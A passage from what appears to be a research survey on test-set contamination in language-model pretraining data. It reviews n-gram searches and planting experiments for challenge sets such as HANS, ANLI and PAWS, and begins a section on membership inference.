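The estimated gain equals the amount by which exposure inflated the score if the search found every leaked item and the flagged items are no easier than the clean ones for a model that has seen neither. Accuracy on the clean subset is then the *a* of the tipping-point formula. The gain would have to be 34.2 points on PAWS and 8.9 on the BoolQ contrast set to bring code-davinci-002 down to RoBERTa's accuracy. On HANS, a gain of 9.7 points would give the two models equal gaps.

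Estimated gains of around ten points from contamination are not unusual on other tests. Singh and colleagues searched the training data of seven models for 13 common benchmarks, none of them a challenge set discussed here. For the largest Llama 1 model, with 65 billion parameters, they estimated gains of 18 points on the programming test HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On about half the benchmarks, larger Llama 1 models also gained more than smaller ones from the same training data. Equal exposure may therefore help a very large prompted model more than the small fine-tuned model it is compared with.

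A small clean subset makes the estimate unreliable. Singh and colleagues divide the gain by a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of clean items. In the example above, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a gain of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. With only 12 clean items, the standard error would be 13 points.

### What the searches found

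Three searches of known training data cover most of the relevant sets, each with a different matching rule.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo 2's public pretraining mix. They looked up two evenly spaced 13-word runs from each premise and hypothesis, and the full text if it had no more than 50 words. A text counted as found if the data contained either run, or if the data contained the full text and that text had at least 13 words.

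In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) assembled their own training mix at Meta from public web data, code and reasoning datasets. They scored each test item by the percentage of its tokens that fell within an 8-token run also found in that mix.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, extended earlier work on C4 to several collections and searched four of them for items from 82 test sets. They counted an item as found if all its input fields, such as the premise and the hypothesis, appeared in the same document. They ignored labels because their format differs between datasets.

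| Set | Data searched | What had to match | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | OLMo 2 mix | 13 words in a row | 72% of premises, 10 of 273 long hypotheses |
| ANLI, round 2 | OLMo 2 mix | 13 words in a row | 71% of premises, 5 of 218 long hypotheses |
| ANLI, round 3 | OLMo 2 mix | 13 words in a row | 34% of premises, 3 of 228 long hypotheses |
| ANLI, round 3 (development set) | Meta researchers' mix | 8 tokens in a row | Almost every item |
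| HANS | Meta researchers' mix | 8 tokens in a row | Little or nothing |
| PAWS, Wikipedia part | C4, OSCAR, The Pile, RedPajama | Both sentences in one document | 0.05%, 0.04%, 0.25%, 0.35% |
| AdversarialQA | The same four | All input fields in one document | 0.03% in each |
| SQuADShifts | The same four | All input fields in one document | 0 to 0.04% |
| MNLI, for comparison | The same four | Both sentences in one document | 1.65%, 1.77%, 2.17%, 2.26% |

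### ANLI: many passages, few hypotheses

The Meta search flags almost every ANLI item, while the other search finds few of the hypotheses. The results differ because the Meta search gives an item a non-zero score for a single match anywhere in it, and ANLI's passages are long. A 50-word passage has 38 runs of thirteen words and 43 runs of eight that could match, whereas a ten-word hypothesis has no runs of thirteen and only three of eight.

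Most of the overlap is source text that appears in the pretraining data of both BERT and RoBERTa. The passages in rounds 1 and 2 come from Wikipedia, and the share of premises found in the pretraining data drops by half in round 3, where many passages come from other sources.

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, so finding them in the pretraining data would be much better evidence of a leak. Only 719 of the 3,200 test hypotheses were long enough for the 13-word search, which found 18 of those 719, or 2.5 per cent. Some of these matches may be false alarms, because a hypothesis with 13 words copied from the passage would also match Wikipedia.

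The search also misses some text that is probably in the pretraining data. It failed to find 28 per cent of the round 1 premises, which come from Wikipedia, perhaps because editors had since changed the articles. If it missed the same share of leaked hypotheses, the true figure would still be only about 3.5 per cent. The figure for short hypotheses is probably similar to that for long ones, since anyone who copied the dataset would have copied both.

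Recall could explain OLMo 2's whole lead over OPT on ANLI in the previous section only if the model recalled 33 per cent of the items. By these counts, its pretraining mix contains verbatim copies of far fewer. The index covers only this mix, so it would not show ANLI items that the developers added at a later stage of training.

Reports on private data are less informative about ANLI. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) describes the most extensive list of reported cases, a public database compiled from the submissions of 23 contributors. The database has ANLI entries for GPT-3, for Google's GLaM, and for FLAN, a model that Google fine-tuned on instructions for many tasks. The summary tables do not separate passages from hypotheses, so all of these overlaps may be in the passages.

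Contamination also has little success to explain in GPT-3's case, since OpenAI reported low scores on ANLI, as Madaan and colleagues point out. OpenAI flagged an item if it had a single match, which made items with long passages easy to flag but could easily miss a copied item in a set of short sentences.

### PAWS and two reading-comprehension sets

The Wikipedia part of PAWS has 8,000 test pairs, so the highest share that Elazar and colleagues found, 0.35 per cent in RedPajama, is 28 pairs. The share in C4 amounts to four pairs. Their rule that both sentences of a pair must appear in the same document suits PAWS well. An n-gram search would flag many pairs just because one sentence is from Wikipedia and a word swap leaves much of it intact. A document that contains both the original and the scrambled version is much more likely to be a copy of the dataset.

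These shares are far below the 57 per cent recall that would erase code-davinci-002's lead over RoBERTa. But they are only indirect evidence about that lead, because Si and colleagues used PAWS-QQP, which Elazar and colleagues do not list.

The share of test items found also varies greatly between collections. Elazar and colleagues found at most 0.20 per cent of the test items from RTE, a small NLI set, in C4, OSCAR and The Pile, but 67.47 per cent in RedPajama. For COPA, a test of cause and effect, the share was at most 1.2 per cent in the first three collections and 100 per cent in RedPajama. One copied file can apparently expose most of a small test set. A low share of PAWS in four public collections therefore does not show that the share in OpenAI's private data was also low.

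AdversarialQA contains reading-comprehension questions that people wrote to make a model fail, much as in ANLI. It has 3,000 test questions, so one question is about 0.03 per cent of the set. SQuADShifts is an out-of-distribution set rather than a challenge set, because it has ordinary questions about text from new sources, such as New York Times articles and Amazon reviews. No pretraining collection contains more than 0.04 per cent of any part of SQuADShifts that Elazar and colleagues list.

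MNLI, the usual in-distribution set for HANS and ANLI, is more exposed than any of these three, at around 2 per cent. This is still too little to change a score much, and any effect would widen the robustness gap.

The CONDA database also lists PAWS, AdversarialQA and SQuADShifts as contaminated in all four collections. These entries closely follow the non-zero results of Elazar and colleagues, so they are probably not independent confirmation. The database counts any share above zero as a contamination event, so its summary tables present PAWS in OSCAR, where about three pairs leaked, the same way as COPA in RedPajama, where every item leaked. Judging a robustness comparison from the database therefore requires the percentages in the individual entries.

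### HANS and contrast sets

The evidence on HANS is weaker. Madaan and colleagues found little or no 8-token overlap between HANS and their training mix. HANS premises average about nine tokens, so a typical premise has only one or two 8-token runs, and the hypotheses are usually too short to have any. Even so, if the mix had contained a plain copy of the HANS file, the search should have flagged the items with longer premises, which number in the thousands out of 30,000. The lack of matches is therefore fairly good evidence that this mix had no such copy. A 13-gram search would have found almost nothing whether or not the mix contained HANS.

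The summary tables by Sainz and colleagues list neither HANS nor any contrast set. They include only sets with a contaminated share above zero, so a missing set may have had a result of zero, or nobody may have submitted a result for it. Elazar and colleagues do not list HANS, ANLI or contrast sets. They left out tests with a single input, because a text such as a film review can be on the web for reasons unrelated to a dataset. That rule excludes IMDb and its contrast set.

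They do report on three of the ten datasets from which Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets. They found 3.05 per cent of BoolQ's test items in OSCAR and at most 0.03 per cent in the other collections. The highest share was 0.14 per cent for MC-TACO, which tests understanding of the timing and duration of events, and zero for ROPES, which tests the ability to apply a passage to a new situation. These figures are for the original items, which would tend to lower a model's contrast-set score if they leaked.

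Contrast sets are also hard to search for because the edited items closely resemble the originals. A 200-word film review has 193 runs of eight words, and changing one word affects at most eight of them. If the original review is in the training data, at least 185 runs of the edited review will match, and nearly every rule will flag it. This is a practical problem, since the CONDA tables list IMDb as contaminated for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A useful search would look up only the runs that contain an edit, though it could still miss short edits if the surrounding words are common.

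### Do models score higher on flagged items?

Finding an item in the training data does not show that it improved a model's score. Madaan and colleagues tested for such an effect by training two models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 3 from scratch, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, on 2 trillion tokens of the mix they had searched. They then computed the estimated performance gain on HANS, ANLI, MNLI, SNLI and αNLI, a set that asks which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. They repeated the calculation for a range of thresholds, from flagging an item for any overlap to flagging it only if most of its tokens matched.

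Madaan and colleagues found virtually no inflation. Large parts of MNLI, SNLI and αNLI counted as contaminated at low thresholds, but the models did no better on the whole sets than on the clean subsets. Almost no HANS items counted as contaminated. On ANLI, the estimated gain from contamination rose sharply at the lowest threshold, where almost every item counted as contaminated. They attribute this to the tiny clean subset, because the estimate fluctuated as they moved items back into it. That seems right, since if only 1 per cent of the 1,200 items were clean, a model that got half of those 12 right would have a standard error of about 14 points.

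The ANLI result is useful because the model did well on the set. With four examples in its prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model passed the score of a fine-tuned BERT baseline after training on about 500 billion tokens. A search of the prompted model's training data gave no sign that contamination was responsible.

The smaller model never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI during this training, so its lack of a gain on those sets is weak evidence about what a better model could do with the same data. The search covered the researchers' own data mix but not the data used to train the released Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, whose scores take up much of the paper.

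The scoring rule is a bigger problem for ANLI. If an item has a 50-word passage and a ten-word hypothesis, a full match on the passage alone gives it a score of about 83 per cent, and a leaked hypothesis could add only the remaining 17 points. At most thresholds, the comparison therefore separates items by how much of the passage appears in the pretraining data. The comparison is decent evidence that exposure to the source text did not help, but it could easily miss a small number of leaked hypotheses.

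Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used their counts from OLMo's data in an experiment with damaged test items. They deleted all the nouns, for example, or shuffled the words. A model that has memorised an item might still recognise the damaged version, and so lose less accuracy on items it has seen. They compared the loss on items whose premise was in the data with the loss on the remaining items, for four models, four test sets (MNLI and the three ANLI rounds) and five kinds of damage.

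Of the 80 comparisons, seven had a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference that excluded zero, and chance alone would produce about four. The differences went in both directions and averaged less than one point. These results show no sign that familiar premises help a model.

The result applies only to premises, since the search found too few hypotheses for a similar comparison. It also concerns the loss of accuracy on damaged items, whereas a robustness comparison uses accuracy on intact ones. Two of the four models, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B, did not come from OLMo's developers, and their training data are not public. For them, a match in OLMo's data shows only that a text was available on the web. The two OLMo 3 models are a better test, although the researchers had to search OLMo 2's data because no index for OLMo 3 was available yet.

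### Choosing *n* and the threshold

Singh and colleagues argue that many developers have underestimated contamination because their searches were too strict. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 33.8 per cent of items had a non-zero contamination score with *n* = 10, and 67.9 per cent did with *n* = 8. Including the additional items increased the estimated gain, which suggests that many of them were real leaks. Across nearly all 13 benchmarks, searches with *n* above 8 missed items that seemed to help the model. Searches that ignored n-grams that were rare in the training data also missed such items, so even one copy may help the model.

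A low threshold instead fills the flagged group with accidental matches. The best threshold depended heavily on the benchmark. For the Llama 1 models, it was about 8 per cent of an item's tokens on MMLU's exam questions, but 40 per cent on Natural Questions, in the one case where a gain was detectable. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the threshold separately for each model and benchmark, using the value at which the estimated gain is largest relative to its standard error.

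This procedure tends to overstate the gain, since it picks the most striking result from many. It also cannot distinguish false alarms from leaked items that did not help the model. This matters little for a robustness comparison, because a leak that does not help a model cannot explain its lead. More seriously, the method fails when a search flags nearly every item, as with ANLI, because no usable clean subset remains.

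Singh and colleagues got the best results from a rule that counts only the longest matching stretch of an item. The usual rule adds up all matching fragments, which may come from unrelated documents. With the longest-stretch rule, they found a significant gain for 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 36 for the rule that Madaan and colleagues applied to HANS and ANLI. They also found gains on the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, where the other rules showed none. Repeating the ANLI analysis with this rule, applied to the hypotheses alone, would be a better test than the one Madaan and colleagues ran.

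### Leaks that leave no gain

A small estimated gain can also be wrong, because the estimate depends on the clean subset being both free of leaks and as difficult as the rest. With HANS, both assumptions can fail at once. Suppose the whole set has leaked, but a search can flag only the half with longer premises. Without the leak, the model would score 50 per cent on the longer half and 80 per cent on the shorter half, and recall adds ten points to each. It now scores 75 per cent on the whole set and 90 per cent on the supposedly clean half. The estimated gain is minus 15 points, although the leak raised the score by ten.

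Flagged and clean items may also differ in difficulty in ANLI's third round. A search is more likely to flag Wikipedia passages than spoken transcripts, so comparing flagged items with clean ones partly means comparing two kinds of text.

Copies in another form are even harder to find. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis note that their search would miss paraphrased or reformatted versions of a benchmark, for example in code repositories. If a file stored HANS sentences as grammatical parses, with a tag before each word, no two words of a sentence would be adjacent, so no n-grams would match. In a small pilot, Singh and colleagues searched by similarity of meaning. The search found similar passages but missed too many, and they warn that this method may struggle to separate leaked answers from text that teaches a model something useful.

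For HANS, the most serious gap in a search for complete test items is that it misses near-duplicates made from the same templates. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on such near-duplicates, its accuracy on the non-entailment parts of HANS rose by at least 84 points. Searching the fine-tuning data for complete test items would have put all of HANS in the clean subset and given an estimated gain of zero.

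A search for the templates themselves could close this gap. It would look for sentence pairs of a given form, whatever their nouns and verbs, such as a passive sentence next to an active one with the same nouns in the same order. HANS has only 118 templates and a small vocabulary, so this should be feasible on a public collection. None of the searches above attempted it, so their results for HANS cover only copies of the test items.

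## Experiments that add test items to pretraining data

To test whether exposure to test items changes a model's score, researchers train two models the same way, except that they add test items to the training data of only one. They then compare the two models' scores on those items. If they choose the items at random, any difference beyond the normal variation between training runs must come from the exposure. Searching the training data for test items can't establish this, because leaked items may simply be easier than the rest.

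None of the experiments below added labelled items from HANS, ANLI, PAWS or contrast sets to pretraining data. The closest NLI study, by Magar and Schwartz (2022), used SNLI, an ordinary NLI dataset. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists this study among earlier work. We can therefore only infer the effect on challenge sets from experiments with other tests.

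### The Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained four pairs of models with the Llama 3 architecture and 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. Both models in a pair had the same training text, but one model's data also contained planted passages, including test items, book excerpts and invented biographies.

Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 web documents that already matched the passages, so that they knew how often each passage occurred. They then randomly assigned each test item to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies (fewer levels for small sets) and inserted each copy between two ordinary documents. All the inserted text together makes up 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger. The items with zero copies also allow a comparison between seen and unseen items within the same model.

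Most of the items came from five established tests: PopQA (factual questions), MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a description), PIQA and WinoGrande. A WinoGrande item is a sentence with a blank and two candidate nouns. In a sentence like "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large", the answer is the trophy, and changing "large" to "small" makes it the suitcase. WinoGrande is the closest of the five to a challenge set because its items come in such pairs and its makers filtered out items that a model could solve from word associations.

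In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test item was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones to memorise an item. In the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies had a weaker effect on nearly every task.

The WinoGrande results are more surprising because the models did worse on the partners of planted items than on items they had not been trained on in any form. Only one item of each pair was planted, and the models apparently gave its memorised answer for the other sentence, where it was wrong. A model could make the same mistake on contrast-set items if the originals had leaked into its pretraining data.

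The format of the planted items also mattered. Wei and colleagues planted some WinoGrande items as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When they tested the items planted as multiple-choice questions in the fill-in format, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. A row of the HANS file has two sentences and a label such as "non-entailment", which is quite different from a prompt that asks whether one sentence implies another and expects "yes" or "no". If the WinoGrande result carries over, a leaked raw file would help a prompted model less than the number of copies suggests.

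Adding test items to the pretraining data did little to improve accuracy on unseen items from the same tests. Accuracy on these items rose slightly for PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings, but fell for WinoGrande. On the usual WinoGrande evaluation, with five solved examples in the prompt, both 1-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens scored 63 per cent, and both models trained on 100 billion scored 59.

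The planted text also included PAWS sentences, but only one from each pair and without labels. Wei and colleagues used them to check whether a model came to favor the wording it was trained on, which is a different task from judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Small score differences between the two models in a Hubble pair may not be due to contamination. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, treat the clean model's score as the score the contaminated model would have had without contamination, but they note that the two models occasionally disagree even on items neither has seen.

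### Accuracy by number of copies

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) report exact accuracies for a similar experiment in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. They mixed questions from seven tests, including WinoGrande and BoolQ, and kept 10,000 out of the training data. They inserted the other questions at random positions 4, 12, 36 or 144 times (their results table gives 32 instead of 36). The models had up to 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla amount, which is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget.

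The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures in brackets, calculated from these scores with the recall formula, are the share of otherwise missed questions that models answered correctly because of exposure.

| Parameters | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 (10%) | 56.9 (25%) | 80.7 (67%) | 96.5 (94%) |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 (20%) | 69.9 (46%) | 89.2 (80%) | 95.5 (92%) |
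| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 (31%) | 81.3 (63%) | 93.0 (86%) | 96.1 (92%) |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 (32%) | 82.3 (63%) | 91.9 (83%) | 95.4 (90%) |

A few copies can therefore produce large memory effects. In the two larger models, four copies produced a recall share of just over 30 per cent, about the share needed to give code-davinci-002 and RoBERTa equal gaps on HANS or the BoolQ contrast set. Twelve copies produced 63 per cent, more than the 57 per cent needed to erase the lead on PAWS. A single copy did much less, often changing accuracy in preliminary runs by only one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

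These figures depend heavily on how much other text the model trains on. Twelve copies raised the accuracy of the 124-million-parameter model by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but had no detectable effect at fifteen times the Chinchilla amount. When both models trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for this model and 20 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model, for which 7 billion tokens is only about a fifth of the Chinchilla amount.

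Bordt and colleagues found, as in Hubble, that gains were confined to the planted questions. They trained one model until it answered over 97 per cent of these correctly, but on 10,000 unseen questions it scored 42.2 per cent, against 41.9 for a clean model. However, they had removed near-duplicates beforehand, because every test they used contained some. The result is therefore not evidence about sets such as HANS, where most items are near-duplicates of others.

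It seems to take far more copies of a test to raise scores when the model has to write out its answers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* using MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with full solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of size, from 34 to 344 million parameters, and number of copies, from 0 to 3,162. Accuracy stayed near the clean baseline up to about ten copies and jumped to its ceiling at around a hundred. A hundred copies make up about 2 per cent of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

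The models had memorised text instead of learning mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or changed only the numbers, accuracy fell to that of models trained on clean text, which was practically zero. Memorisation also began with fewer copies of the test items than accuracy alone would suggest. After training on even one copy, almost all the models predicted the reference solutions better than a model trained only on clean text was estimated to do, however long it trained.

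Long MATH solutions were harder for models to reproduce than short ones, and a challenge-set label is much shorter than a MATH solution. A model would therefore probably need fewer than a hundred copies of a HANS or PAWS item to reproduce its label.

### Inputs with and without labels

The experiments so far planted the answers along with the questions. To find out how much the answers matter, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained three versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The training data contained no planted items for the first version, the test inputs for the second, and the inputs followed by the evaluation prompt and the correct answer for the third. Each figure below is the average of three training runs with one planted copy.

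| Test and measure | Nothing planted | Inputs only | Inputs, prompt and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, ROUGE-L (overlap with the reference) | 16.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| SQuAD reading comprehension, F1 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| SST-2 film-review sentiment, accuracy | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU exam questions, accuracy | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |

On CNN/Daily Mail and SQuAD, where the answer is a piece of text, adding only the test inputs to the pretraining data gave nearly half and about 30 per cent, respectively, of the gain from adding inputs with answers. This fits the view that seeing the inputs helps somewhat through familiarity, but less than seeing them with answers.

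The two classification tests, SST-2 and MMLU, are closer to HANS and PAWS, but their results are not very informative. Always answering "positive" would score 55.8 per cent on SST-2, more than any of the three models, and guessing would score 25 per cent on MMLU. Adding inputs alone to the pretraining data appeared to give better results on SST-2 than adding labelled inputs, but both models could barely do the task. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the prompts and labels added noise for a small model.

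Jiang and colleagues also added up to 20 copies of the test items to the pretraining data. Scores on SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD rose at first, then began to fall at about ten copies, in some cases to below where they started. Bordt and colleagues found no such decline at 144 copies, and the low scores in Jiang's experiment make the pattern hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues say it may not hold for all datasets and corpora.

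Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the rest. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on data that included 60 labelled copies of MMLU scored 23.9 per cent on it, only one percentage point above an uncontaminated model. Bordt and colleagues' model of the same size, trained on data that included 36 copies of a mixture of test questions, scored 93 per cent on that mixture, about 22 per cent of which was MMLU. Even if all its errors were on MMLU questions, it must have answered at least two thirds of them correctly.

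The form of the answer may explain the difference. Jiang's models had to choose a letter from A to D, while Bordt and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answers. A model that has memorised a passage can give its ending a high probability without having learned to connect a question to an arbitrary letter. Challenge-set labels resemble the letters, since PAWS labels are 0 or 1 and HANS uses the same two labels across 30,000 examples. If this explanation is right, the recall shares in the table above are too high for challenge sets.

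### Removing overlapping text

Researchers can instead remove text that resembles a test and retrain the model. If the score depended on that text, it should fall. Jiang and colleagues did this with GPT-2, using two n-gram rules to find documents that overlapped with their tests. Depending on the rule and its settings, they removed from about 3 to more than 30 per cent of the tokens.

The scores did not change consistently. In some cases, the model did about as well after losing over 30 per cent of its training text. Jiang and colleagues conclude that n-gram rules often flag documents that are not contaminated. However, the experiment is a weak test of the effect of contamination because a model that starts near chance has little accuracy to lose. For HANS, a better experiment would remove NLI sentence pairs with the same structures, retrain a model that does well on the set, and measure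 its HANS score again. None of these studies did this.

### Forgetting

The results on dilution suggest that models forget. To test this directly, Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on fifteen times the Chinchilla amount of text (about 2.5 billion tokens per multiple), adding the questions only during the second multiple. After one more multiple of clean text, the model still did better on those questions, regardless of how many copies had been added. After five, the advantage was gone, even for questions repeated 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same questions and also found significant forgetting.

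They also tried a larger model, a partly trained OLMo-7B. Adding four benchmarks to its training data, four times each, raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After they continued normal training for 13 per cent of the remaining schedule, 87 per cent of this gain had disappeared. The difference from the clean model was no longer significant on WinoGrande, but about two points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

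Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, each step multiplies the existing weights by (1 − γλ) before adding an update from the new data. The share of an update from step *t* that survives to the final step *T* is therefore

(1 − γₜ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₜ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ).

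With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for instance, about 5 per cent of an update remains after 100,000 steps. In Bordt and colleagues' tests on the small model, forgetting was always faster than this calculation predicts. By the same calculation, the first 40 per cent of OLMo-7B's training and the first 10 per cent of Llama 3 405B's would leave no direct trace in the final weights. These estimates are rough, because the supporting experiments used a far smaller model.

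The timing of exposure matters. For six of the Hubble models, the planted passages appeared in only one half or one quarter of training. Models trained on them in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end, while those trained on them in the last quarter memorised more than models trained on the same copies throughout. Bordt and colleagues also found that early copies matter least, but they found the strongest effect for copies spread evenly over training.

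Forgetting also requires new text. When Bordt and colleagues kept training a model on the same 100 million tokens, it retained part of its advantage on the planted questions. Three passes through MNLI also repeat the same text, and total only some tens of millions of tokens. This suggests that fine-tuning on MNLI would not erase a memorised HANS file, which matters when comparing prompted and fine-tuned versions of one model.

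Fine-tuning can nevertheless weaken memorisation quickly if the new task is similar. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on the MATH training problems, which have the same format as the test. Fine-tuning made the test solutions more predictable for models with fewer than ten copies of the test in pretraining, made no difference at ten copies, and made the solutions less predictable above ten. It also helped in 14 of 17 cases on altered problems that the models had never seen, so the models were learning the task while losing the memorised solutions.

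A model can still keep some of the benefit of contamination after fine-tuning. Palavalli and colleagues further pretrained GPT-2 Large on test items mixed with web text, then fine-tuned it on the same dataset's training items. On SAMSum, a set of chat summaries, this raised ROUGE-L from 25.8 to 27.0. Further pretraining on other SAMSum items instead raised it to 26.4, so about half of the gain came from training on similar material. On question answering, adding the test items usually helped more than adding similar ones. The added items came immediately before fine-tuning, so the model had little time to forget them.

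None of these experiments fine-tuned a contaminated model on a different dataset, such as fine-tuning a model on MNLI when its pretraining data included HANS. The MATH result suggests that heavy exposure to the test items would favour the prompted version, because fine-tuning removes part of what the model has memorised. With only a few copies in the pretraining data, fine-tuning has less memorised material to remove, and the two versions may benefit about equally.

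### Soft contamination

A gain could also come from semantic duplicates of test items in the training data. These duplicates are worded differently but require the same solution, so learning to solve one item is enough to solve the other. Spiesberger and colleagues studied such duplicates, whose presence in training data they call soft contamination.

The researchers searched a 1 per cent sample of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model, and all the data from its later training stages. They used a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared these lists to find the closest matches to each test item. A language model judged whether a sample of the matches were real duplicates. On 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, it missed some duplicates but rarely accepted a false one.

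Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 per cent of problems from the programming site CodeForces. No standard decontamination method removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. No duplicates were found for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems set in stories.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in each test and then evaluated it on both halves. The table shows percentage accuracy for one kind of semantic duplicate per test. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

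| Test | Before | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen half | Semantic duplicates: unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |

On MuSR, the gain carried over fully to the unseen half, but accuracy on a related set of detective stories did not rise. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at the test but not at the broader skill. Their evidence that the broader skill did not improve is thin, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the detective stories both before and after training. On MBPP, semantic duplicates also raised the score on a separate programming test from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent, which looks more like real learning. On ZebraLogic, the duplicates hardly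 helped, and one heavily altered kind lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

The fine-tuning examples also contained step-by-step reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how that model approaches such problems, and the gains were larger when a better model wrote the reasoning.

A second experiment used a smaller dose. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given test item. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 items. Compared with clean fine-tuning, accuracy on the unseen half was 11.4 points higher for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. About half of the Olmo difference arose because the clean model got worse during training. The dose is less natural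 than the MBPP estimate suggests, since MuSR had no duplicates in the Olmo data and MuSR material made up 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples.

### What leaked templates could teach

HANS has 30,000 items built from 118 templates, so one copy of the file contains about 250 labelled examples of each template on average. Counting copies of individual items would therefore understate a model's exposure to the templates. None of these studies tested whether a model could learn the templates from such a file during pretraining.

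The fine-tuning results make it plausible that pretraining on some HANS items would raise accuracy on unseen ones. Training on MuSR items raised accuracy on unseen MuSR items by 20 points, and HANS items from one template resemble each other more closely than most reasoning problems do. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had already raised BERT's accuracy to 100 per cent on the hard parts of HANS by fine-tuning it on items from the same templates.

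The WinoGrande result suggests the same, although there the effect lowered the score. Models reused a memorised answer on a very similar sentence that had a different correct answer. Items from one HANS template share a label, so reusing a memorised answer within a template would give the right answer.

The pretraining experiments give less support to the idea. Schaeffer's models failed reworded MATH problems whose answers had not changed, even after training on hundreds of copies of the originals. Hubble models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions with their answers could not answer the original questions, though models trained on paraphrased biographies could retrieve the facts in new contexts. A single HANS file would also probably appear in training as one block or a few, and much of its effect could fade unless it appeared late in training.

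### Realistic numbers of copies

Few test items seem to occur often in web text. Bordt and colleagues compared their 44,000 questions with 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Most questions had no significant overlap. Long matches were mostly in BoolQ, MMLU and ARC-Easy (a set of school science questions), and usually occurred fewer than ten times. Many of the BoolQ matches included the passage but not the answer.

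For recent models, a few copies of a test item early in training should have little effect. Twelve copies had no measurable effect on a 124-million-parameter model trained on fifteen times its Chinchilla amount of data, and Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times its Chinchilla amount. This is an extrapolation from 124 million parameters to 70 billion, but the OLMo-7B results support it. Large gains from verbatim exposure would need many more copies, or copies near the end of training.

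That reassurance does not apply to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but trained on only about 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the Chinchilla amount for its size. The closest experiment is the one in which a 1.6-billion-parameter model gained 20 points from four copies of the test items, and larger models memorise more readily. OpenAI has not published how long it trained code-davinci-002. If the schedule was similar to GPT-3's, a few labelled copies in a suitable format could have produced enough recall to account for the model's advantage on HANS or the BoolQ contrast set, unless later training on code removed that recall.

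If the model memorised like the 1.6-billion-parameter model, it would have needed more copies on PAWS, between four and twelve of nearly every pair. That many usable copies seem unlikely, because the official PAWS-QQP files do not contain the pairs, and rebuilt copies would not look like the question in a prompt.

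## Membership inference on challenge-set items

When developers keep their training data private, outsiders can still use membership inference, which looks for signs in a model's behaviour that it was trained on a particular text. Training makes a language model give higher probabilities to the texts in its training data, which researchers call members. An unusually high probability for a HANS or ANLI item might therefore mean that the item was a member, but it is hard to decide what counts as unusual.

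### Scores from token probabilities

The simplest test uses the model's loss on a text. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_N,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

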